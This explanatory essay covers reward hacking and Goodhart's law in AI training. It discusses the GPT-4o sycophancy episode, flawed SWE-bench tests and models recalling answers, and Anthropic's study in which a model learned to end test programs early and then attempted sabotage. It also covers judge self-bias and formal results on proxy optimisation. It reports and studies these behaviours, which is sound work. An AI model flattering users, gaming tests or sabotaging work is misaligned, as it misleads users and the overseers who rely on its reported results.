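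Suppose that raters compare answers of 50 to 300 words, and that the longer ones are usually better because they explain more. A reward model trained on these comparisons learns to give points for length. It agrees with the raters on 80% of held-out pairs, which also run from 50 to 300 words. Reinforcement learning then produces answers of 1,000 words, which the reward model scores even higher. The 80% agreement is not evidence that these scores are right, because no rater has seen an answer that long. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) also uses length as an example, and mentions optimised models that wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

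Longer training may also widen the gap between the judge's score and the quality of the answers, because a language model can keep finding new kinds of answers that the judge overrates. With a model that predicts medical costs, longer training can at most lead to perfect predictions of the bills.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

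The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a test reported by Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes this behaviour, called sycophancy, as tailoring answers to quirks of the people who rate them without making the answers better.

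OpenAI gave two explanations within days. In the shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback, which led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". In the longer account of 2 May, it more cautiously offered an "early assessment" that several changes which had each looked beneficial alone may together have weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

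Harmless-looking additions can do this. For example, suppose a user shows the chatbot a weak business plan. The main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give the honest answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Weight on the main signal | Weight on users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
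| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

If users' ratings have a weight of 0.2, the honest answer still scores higher than the flattering one, and the new signal looks safe. If a second team then adds another signal with the same weight that also favors flattery, the flattering answer scores higher, although neither addition would have been enough alone. OpenAI has not published its actual weights or a comparison of versions trained with and without each change, so nobody outside the company can tell how much users' ratings contributed.

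OpenAI had tested the update before launch. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who got the new model seemed to like it. But OpenAI measured reactions partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had used for the new reward signal. If people tend to give flattering answers a thumbs-up, flattery would raise the model's scores in both training and the trial. So although the trial was good evidence that the update had raised the criterion, it was poor evidence that the update gave people better advice.

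Expert testers also spent time talking to the new model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style, but none named sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk before and had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. The company therefore had to weigh the testers' vague unease against favourable numbers, and it chose to launch, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

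By Sunday 27 April the company had recognized a problem with the model's behavior. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT then had 500 million users a week, so even a few days of bad advice could reach many people.

The company could reverse the update quickly because it still had the old model and because the flaw was easy to see in ordinary conversations, just as it was easy to see that the essay scorer never gave a 6. It promised to test for sycophancy, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the figures look good, and to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction may be a better proxy than a thumbs-up, but people can stay satisfied for a long time with a chatbot that agrees with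 them.

### Measuring the rise and fall of true quality

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had studied the underlying problem three years earlier. Measuring how true quality changes during training would have required an enormous number of human ratings, so they replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and defined true quality as its score.

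The gold judge labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by picking the answer it scored higher in each pair. The researchers held out a tenth of the pairs and used the rest to train imitation judges with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model from the GPT-3 series against each imitation judge and used the gold judge to score the resulting answers.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model stays the same but writes $n$ answers to each prompt, and the imitation judge picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm changes the language model itself. Both times the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the imitation judge's score kept climbing. The gold scores fitted two formulas:

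$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\ln d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score over the original model. The distance $d$ is $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$, the square root of the divergence between the optimised and the original model, and measures how far optimisation has gone. The coefficient $\alpha$ determines how quickly true quality improves at the start, and $\beta$ determines how strongly the imitation judge's errors reduce it later. Both depend on the judge and on the method, which the subscripts mark. The second formula probably fails very close to $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.

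The best place to stop is where the slope of the gain is zero. For best-of-$n$, this is at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and the gain falls to zero at $e$ (about 2.7) times that distance.

With best-of-$n$, the divergence depends only on $n$ and equals $\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$. The next table uses invented coefficients, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, and assumes that the imitation judge's score rises by 1.2 for each unit of distance.

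| Answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | Imitation judge's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 2.28 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 1.16 |

A developer who sees only the third column would continue to 60,000 answers and probably further. The last step adds 0.8 to the reported score but makes the answers slightly worse.

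Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after looking at results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. They had less success with a formula for the imitation judge's own score, which is unfortunate because that is the score developers have.

Larger imitation judges had smaller values of $\beta$, so true quality peaked later and higher. Training the judges on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly did better than chance, whatever their size. Increasing the trained language model's size from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters barely moved the peak. Developers often add a penalty on divergence to keep the model close to its starting point. This penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping earlier, though this result may depend on the settings.

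Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the range on which the imitation judge was trained, like the 1,000-word answers above. Random errors in the judge cannot explain the fall. If its score were true quality plus ordinary independent noise, choosing higher-scoring answers would sometimes favor those that scored well by luck, but it would still raise true quality on average.

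Developers can therefore collect fresh ratings as the model changes and train a new judge on them. If they cover the same distance in $k$ rounds, and the coefficients stay the same in each, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d\ln k$. But fresh ratings narrow only the gap between the judge and the raters. The experiment treats the gold judge as always right, so it leaves out cases in which people choose an answer that merely looks good. In the GPT-4o episode, people did like the answers, so collecting the same kind of ratings from more people would probably have confirmed the mistake.

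### How much more ratings help

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of ratings. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model, in which the true quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution. They prove that

$$\Delta\ \le\ \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gain in average true quality, $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among possible answers, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt, and $K$ is the earlier limit on divergence. The reasoning is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, about $2pM$ of them relevant to the prompt. Even someone who knew each answer's exact quality could do no better than pick the best one, and the best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution lies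 at most about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations above the average.

This ceiling rises slowly as comparisons are added. With $p=0.1$, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises it from $3.9\sigma$ to $4.9\sigma$. The formula also shows when to stop, because going beyond a divergence of about $\ln(pM)$ risks exploiting the judge. Doubling the number of ratings raises that limit by only $\ln 2$, or about 0.7.

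Aouad and colleagues repeated the earlier experiment with a gold judge of 70 billion parameters, imitation judges of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest judge, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, $\sqrt M$ explained 80.3%, and $M$ explained 57.1%. The returns to more ratings clearly diminish, but the exact formula is less certain because $\ln M$ explained almost as much, 99.0%. The researchers optimised by selecting or reweighting stored answers, and have not yet tested the formula with human raters or by training a language model.

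### Automatic tests that pass bad code and fail good code

For programming tasks, developers can use tests in place of a reward model. The language model changes a program, a computer runs the tests, and the reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. This reward still depends on human judgment because someone has to write the tests, though it seems more objective than human taste.

The best-studied tests of this kind are in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. The tests for each problem come from the code change a human programmer originally made to solve it, and the model does not see them. Developers use the benchmark to compare finished models, so its flaws affect reported quality more directly than they affect training, but the same flaws in a reward would shape training too.

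OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved reliably in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the problems, a solution had to match particular implementation details to pass the tests, and in 18.8% the tests checked for features that were not in the description. In one case the tests call a function named `get_annotation`, which the description does not mention, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.

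These figures cover problems that the company picked because models struggled with them. About 82 of them are faulty, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now calls the benchmark "flawed", after earlier estimating an error rate of 5% to 10%. Epoch also tells the models it tests not to change the test files, partly because a correct solution that also renames a method would otherwise count as a failure.

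OpenAI had tried to prevent this when it created SWE-bench Verified. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* listed overly specific tests among the faults of the original SWE-bench, and three experts checked every problem before it entered the new version. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro. Five months later, its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken.

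Tests also accept work that programmers would reject. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, along with human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, without knowing which were which. They approved only 68% of the human changes, so METR divided the models' results by that figure to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some were badly written, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not solve the problem.

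METR cautions that the models had one attempt each and, unlike a human programmer, no chance to respond to comments. The newest of them also dated from 2025. But the result shows that these tests don't measure how tidy the code is. A tidy solution and a messy one both earn a 1 if they pass, so training on that reward doesn't favor the tidy one.

METR found few cases of the opposite error, in which tests reject a valid solution. Its maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 problems and found a valid solution to only one of those problems. This is compatible with OpenAI's audit, because a faulty test doesn't affect the result when the model's solution is wrong anyway, and because OpenAI looked only at problems that one of its models had often failed.

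### Models that exploit the tests

A test that rejects most correct solutions still rewards any model that can find out which solutions it accepts. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from the project's release notes. OpenAI found that all the leading models it examined could reproduce some of the original solutions or descriptions, which must have been in their training data. A model may therefore score higher on this benchmark because it recalls more of the answers.

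Models can also look up the answers. The copy of a project used in a test may contain its later history, including the human solution, so Epoch AI deletes that history and blocks internet access. Such precautions matter more in training, which makes a model more likely to repeat any shortcut that earned a reward.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers at Anthropic examined how such shortcuts affect a model's behaviour on other tasks. They told a language model about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the test program early so that it reported success. They then trained the model on real programming tasks that allowed such cheating. As expected, it learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious requests and to attempt sabotage when it worked as a programming assistant, although the training rewarded neither.

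Further training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in tests that resembled them, but it still behaved badly in longer programming work. Telling the model during training that the shortcuts were acceptable in that setting largely prevented the wider bad behaviour, though the model still used the shortcuts. One interpretation is that a model that cheats against its instructions also learns to ignore instructions more generally. The researchers gave the model information about how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating was possible, so the experiment is good evidence that a flawed reward can affect unrelated behaviour, but weak evidence of how often it does.

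### Other models and checklists as judges

Most tasks have no tests to run, so developers increasingly ask a capable language model to grade the answers, often with a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. Unlike a reward model trained on thousands of preferences, a rubric makes the standard explicit, so an expert can read it and object. But it covers only what its writers thought of. If a rubric for medical answers gives a point for each of ten possible warnings, a model can earn full marks by listing all ten every time, even when the patient needs to hear one of them clearly.

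Epoch AI uses rubrics to grade models on work that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models scored 65% on average in the first round. They argue that ordinary benchmarks overstate how useful models are, partly because benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade. In the next round, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

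A model that acts as a judge may also favour its own work. *When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues compared 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce this bias and sometimes made it worse. The bias matters most when developers train a model on its own verdicts or those of a closely related model. The judge may then give high rewards to answers in the models' usual style even when a different answer is better, and training will reinforce faults that the judge cannot recognise. A judge from another company might help, provided it does not share the trained model's habits.

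Models have improved much faster at finding definite mistakes. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested how well models detect errors in research papers that evaluate public policies. Early reasoning models found about 30% of the errors, and eighteen months later the best model found 99% in a set of cases with one error each. This share, called recall, does not count false alarms, so a judge that objected to every paper would have a recall of 100%. The researchers measured false alarms separately, with a different model.

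A recall of 99% is a strong reason to use such a model to check finished papers, but a weaker reason to train another model on its verdicts. Suppose a model writes 1,000 flawed papers and the judge catches 990. If the developers reward the ten that passed, the next version will write more papers with the kinds of flaws the judge misses, and the judge's recall on those papers will be lower than 99%.

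## When a higher score stops meaning a better system

When developers keep the best-scoring of several candidates, the winner is usually better than the others, but part of its lead comes from errors in the score. Training a model on the papers that slip past a judge is an extreme case of this. More data will remove errors that come from chance, but not those that arise because the criterion measures the wrong thing.

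### Chance errors and criterion errors

Let $V$ be how well a candidate serves the aim, expressed on the same scale as the criterion. Let $Q$ be the score it would get on an unlimited supply of cases like the held-out ones, and $\hat Q_n$ its score on the $n$ held-out cases that the developers actually have. Then

$$\hat Q_n = V + (Q-V) + (\hat Q_n-Q)$$

The last bracket is the chance variation from which cases ended up in the held-out data, and it shrinks as $n$ grows. The middle bracket is the difference between the criterion and the aim. It does not depend on $n$, so the housing association would learn nothing new about lost homes by doubling the number of held-out tenants.

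For accuracy, statisticians can put a limit on the luck. If the developers compare $k$ candidates, the luckiest of them gains on average at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{2n}}$$

For 1,000 candidates, the formula gives 5.9 percentage points with 1,000 held-out cases and 0.6 with 100,000. It assumes that the developers built every candidate before seeing any score. Repeated tuning on the same cases can make the inflation larger.

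### The best of 100 candidates

Suppose the candidates' true values follow a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each score is the true value plus an independent error with the same distribution. The variances add to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$. The highest of 100 standard normal draws is 2.51 on average, so the best of 100 scores averages about $1.414\times2.51=3.55$.

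True value and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average they also contribute equally to any one high score:

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid \text{score}=s]=\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_e^2}\,s=\frac{s}{2}$$

The winner's expected true value is therefore about 1.77. Developers who could select by true value directly would get 2.51.

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value if selected directly |
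|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

*Photons = Tokens* (2026) uses a model of this kind and shows that the genuine share of the gain stays fixed at the squared correlation between score and true value, which is one half here. Its conclusion that only a better proxy helps, and stronger optimisation does not, is too pessimistic for this model, because the true value keeps rising down the table. The exaggeration also rises, so a developer who trusts the score will overestimate the winner by more and more.

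If the error comes from sampling luck, using four times as many held-out cases cuts its variance to a quarter and raises the winner's expected true value from 1.77 to 2.24. A second test on fresh cases also reveals the exaggeration, because the winner will score about 1.77 instead of 3.55. If the error lies in the criterion, each candidate has the same error in every test. The winner scores 3.55 again on fresh cases, and its developers will probably take this as confirmation.

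### A fresh test after a decade of reuse

Researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked how much of the progress was real. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources, repeating the original steps for choosing and labelling them.

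The models did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But their ranking hardly changed, and a straight line described the relationship well:

$$\text{CIFAR-10: } a_{\text{new}}=1.69\,a_{\text{old}}-72.7\%\qquad \text{ImageNet: } a_{\text{new}}=1.11\,a_{\text{old}}-20.2\%$$

CIFAR-10 models that score 90% and 95% on the old images would score about 79% and 88% on the new ones, so the better model's lead would grow from 5 points to more than 8. The newest models lost the least accuracy. They came after the most rounds of tuning, so they should have lost the most if reuse of the old images had produced the progress.

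Recht and colleagues think the new images were a little harder. Paid workers had confirmed which object each ImageNet photograph showed. When the researchers chose new photographs that the largest share of workers had accepted, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the old images. When they chose new photographs with acceptance rates similar to those of the old ones, average accuracy was 12 points lower. All these photographs had correct labels, so accuracy depends heavily on small decisions about which cases enter a test.

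The experiment cannot rule out that reuse inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the ranking intact. Still, the experiment and the study of machine learning competitions by Roelofs and others together provide strong evidence that repeated use of a large held-out set does less damage than textbooks warn, possibly because researchers build fairly similar models and so have fewer chances to exploit quirks of the test.

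This addresses the worry about chance and reuse, but not the possibility that the criterion measures the wrong thing, because the new photographs were labeled in the same way as the old ones. Likewise, a test on new patients' bills would not have revealed the problem with using cost as the label.

### When a few errors are very large

Normally distributed errors do little harm because very large ones are very rare. Suppose instead that the score is correct for 99 candidates in 100, but one in 100 has a flaw that adds between 10 and 1,000 points, as when a program makes its own tests report success. If the pool contains any flawed candidates, the one with the most added points gets the highest score, and its true value is on average 0.

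| Candidates | Chance that at least one has the flaw | Winner's expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1.39 |
| 25 | 22% | 1.53 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.92 |
| 500 | 99% | 0.02 |

Trying more candidate systems improves the one selected, up to about 25 candidates. Beyond that, the selected system gets worse even though its score keeps rising. With 500 candidates, it is no better than one picked at random.

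El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove general results showing that the effect of more selection depends on the tail of the error's distribution, or how quickly the probability falls as errors get larger. With normal errors, the link between score and true value among the top candidates weakens, but extremely slowly. With exponential errors and a goal that has an upper limit, the true value reaches a plateau, so more selection neither helps nor harms. With errors that follow a power law and have a heavier tail than the goal, more selection makes the result worse. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises the pattern as benign, weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law, with the benign form occurring when the goal has the heavier tail.

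For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective to be. If $\rho$ is the correlation between score and goal over all candidates, keeping a smaller fraction than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ can be counterproductive. That fraction is nearly half for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. To choose the top 1% safely, developers would need a correlation of 0.99995. The limit is far too strict for normally distributed errors. In the first example, the correlation was only 0.71, and choosing the best of 100 still brought a large gain. To decide how selective to be, developers therefore need to know how large the rare errors are, as well as the correlation measured on ordinary candidates.

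If the error is independent of the true value, selection cannot do worse on average than a random choice, because a higher true value always improves a candidate's chance of a high score. This guarantee no longer holds if the worst candidates also have the most extreme errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case, in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, yet the winner's expected value falls without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops the same classification without assuming independence.

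### Errors that fall on one group

An error can also be small but shared by a whole group. Suppose patient groups A and B are the same size and have the same standard normal distribution of need. The score is need plus a standard normal error, minus one point for everyone in group B, as might happen if that group gets less care for the same illness. A programme admits everyone who scores above 3, which is about 1% of all patients. Only 12% of those admitted come from group B. At the threshold, expected need is 2.0 for a patient from group B and 1.5 for a patient from group A.

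If better data remove the random error completely and the programme stays the same size, Group B's share of the places falls from 12% to 5%, and its patients must be a full point sicker to get in. Random errors had previously put some of these patients over the threshold. Better predictions improve selection within each group but make it less equal between the groups, and the average score does not show this change.

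### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart, who noted in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people rely on them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. The basketball example in the table comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), and the other examples come from Manheim and Garrabrant.

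| Variant | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses large errors | A coach who picks basketball players by height alone misses shorter players with more skill |
| Extremal | Optimisation leads into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds | A wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit |
| Causal | Acting on the measure changes its relationship to the goal | Many windmills in one area slow the wind that the planners had measured |
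| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the measure | People breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

The normal example above is purely regressional. Manheim and Garrabrant call this variant unavoidable because every inexact measure has it. *Embedded Agency* points out that it is also the easiest to correct, because developers can shrink each score according to how unreliable it is. Suppose candidate X scores 4 in a small test with an error variance of 3, and candidate Y scores 3 in a larger test with a variance of 0.5. The expected true values are $4/(1+3)=1$ and $3/(1+0.5)=2$, so Y is the better choice. If all the scores are equally unreliable, shrinking them corrects the developers' expectations but does not change which candidate wins.

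The correction requires an estimate of the error, which old data can't reliably provide in the other three variants. For an extremal problem, developers need cases from the new conditions, such as human ratings of 1,000-word answers. For a causal problem, they usually need an experiment to find out what happens when somebody acts on the measure. For instance, a teacher who trains pupils in exam technique may raise their marks on two tests but weaken the connection between the two. Adversarial problems depend on how capable the other party is. In 2022 Gao and colleagues did not expect to see adversarial problems because their language models were too weak to manipulate a judge, but later models learned to end a test program early and collect the reward.

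### Leaving out part of the aim

Many criteria are incomplete rather than noisy. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a system whose designer cares about $L$ attributes of the world but can include only some of them in the proxy. They assume that more of any attribute is better, that a limited resource forces trade-offs between attributes, and that the system raises the proxy until it can go no higher.

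In the paper's example, a recommender system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall utility is the sum of these four attributes. Their squares can add up to no more than 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy because they are easier to measure. The figures below are for one possible path, on which no attribute can fall below zero.

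| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Overall utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the utility rise together, so early tests would support the choice of proxy. Past the second row, each further gain in revenue lowers the utility, because the losses in diversity and well-being outweigh it. The system keeps increasing revenue anyway, because the proxy includes every gain in revenue, however small, and leaves out those losses.

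Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles in a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. They also prove that overall utility ends below any chosen level if, roughly, large changes in any direction are either impossible or undesirable and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every choice of proxy attributes that leaves out at least one attribute. In the table, the floor at zero limits the damage.

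The theorem applies better to systems that can move resources than to a score that only predicts. Training a model on rent accounts takes nothing away from tenants. But the housing association's advisers can make only 300 calls, so once they use the score, a call to a seasonal worker may mean one fewer to a family about to be evicted.

The model also suggests two remedies. If the system can hold the omitted attributes constant, every gain in a suitably built proxy is a real gain. Alternatively, the designers can watch the results and replace the proxy at short intervals with one built from the attributes that currently matter most. In the table, they would add diversity and well-being at about the second row. This second remedy works if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the time between updates, but lock-in rules it out.

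### Is any proxy safe to optimise?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if switching from one policy to another can never raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. A policy is a complete rule for what a system does in each situation. A proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders.

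Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer those two. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. Although it omits the kitchen, a plan with a higher score is never worse for the owner. Ignoring differences in value can be safe too. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, the robot can treat them as equal, since any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3, the robot might clean the attic and the bedroom, worth 2.5 together, instead of the more valuable kitchen.

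These safe proxies exist because the robot has only eight plans, one for each set of rooms. If it can also act at random, one possible policy cleans only the attic with probability 0.6 and otherwise cleans nothing. Under the proxy for attic and bedroom, this policy scores 0.6 and cleaning only the kitchen scores 0. The proxy is now hackable, because the owner gets 0.6 from the random policy and 1 from cleaning the kitchen.

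Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the policies include every small variation of at least one random policy, then a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or gives them all the same value. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often each action occurs in each situation, and two such sums that never disagree within a small region must rank everything alike. For a finite list of policies, by contrast, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. A developer who picks from 50 finished candidates is in this more favourable position, but the theorem does not show how to find such a proxy without knowing the true reward.

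This definition is very strict because it counts a proxy as hackable even if the only conflict involves behaviour that training would never produce. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They show that almost no proxy comes with an unconditional guarantee, but not that optimising a typical proxy does harm.

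Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a more practical test. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and require only that the proxy and the true reward be positively correlated ($r>0$) over the situations and actions that occur under it. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic. Average speed is a good proxy for short journey times when people drive normally. But the cars that maximised it blocked the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while everyone behind them waited indefinitely.

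Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the correlation says little about it. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore limit how far the new policy $\pi$ may move from the base policy $\pi_0$. Let $\mu_\pi$ be the share of time that a policy spends in each combination of situation and action. If the new policy does only things that sometimes happen under the base policy, then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\pi_0}}-1\right]$$

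Both gains $\Delta$ are measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.63. If $\chi^2$ is 9, the formula guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 0.34, so the new policy may be worse than the base policy.

The team trained policies with a penalty based on $\chi^2$ and compared their true rewards with those of other policies. Higher numbers are better, and the first two rows are in thousands.

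| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | Proxy with penalty | True reward optimised directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |

Without the penalty, optimising a well-correlated proxy was far worse than leaving the base policy alone. With it, the policies improved on the base policy in all three simulations, and the same pattern held for a language model and a simple grid game. The penalty covers the situations a policy reaches as well as its actions. This mattered for insulin dosing, where slightly smaller doses each time eventually took patients' blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

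The figures probably overstate how well the method works somewhat, because they use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which developers cannot look up outside a simulation. Developers would also need some direct measurements of the true reward under the base policy to estimate $r$. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) instead uses feedback to change the proxy, and proves under its own assumptions that optimising the repaired proxy cannot produce a policy worse than the reference policy.

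A system's capabilities also affect how good its proxy has to be. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its model, that a sufficiently capable system that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the designers put an astronomical amount of information into the proxy. But the paper also proves that if the system's capabilities are limited enough, even a little information is enough for some proxy to improve on the present. It calls this Goldilocks' law. The second theorem supports limiting a system's capabilities, but it shows only that a suitable proxy and limit exist, not how to choose them.

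### Equal scores, different models

A quality measure can also give equal scores to models that differ in important ways. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can return many models with equally good scores on held-out data.

In a simple model of an epidemic, the number of infected people initially grows at the rate $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission per day and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. A fitted model with $\beta=0.3$ and $D=10$ and another with $\beta=0.7$ and $D=2$ both give a growth rate of 0.2, so they match the early figures equally well. But the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts less than 5%. More precise counts from the early weeks would not distinguish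 the two models, but counts from later weeks would.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number a computer uses to generate the random choices in training. The classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs hardly predicted which classifiers would be most accurate on the pixelated ones.

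In another experiment, the researchers built 1,000 genetic scores to predict the pressure inside a person's eye. Each score used different variants from the same clusters of closely correlated genetic variants, and all performed about equally well on a mainly British population. On people the researchers classed as non-British, performance varied much more, and its rank correlation with performance on the British test set was only 0.135. Choosing the score that performed best on the British test set was therefore little better than choosing one at random for the non-British group.

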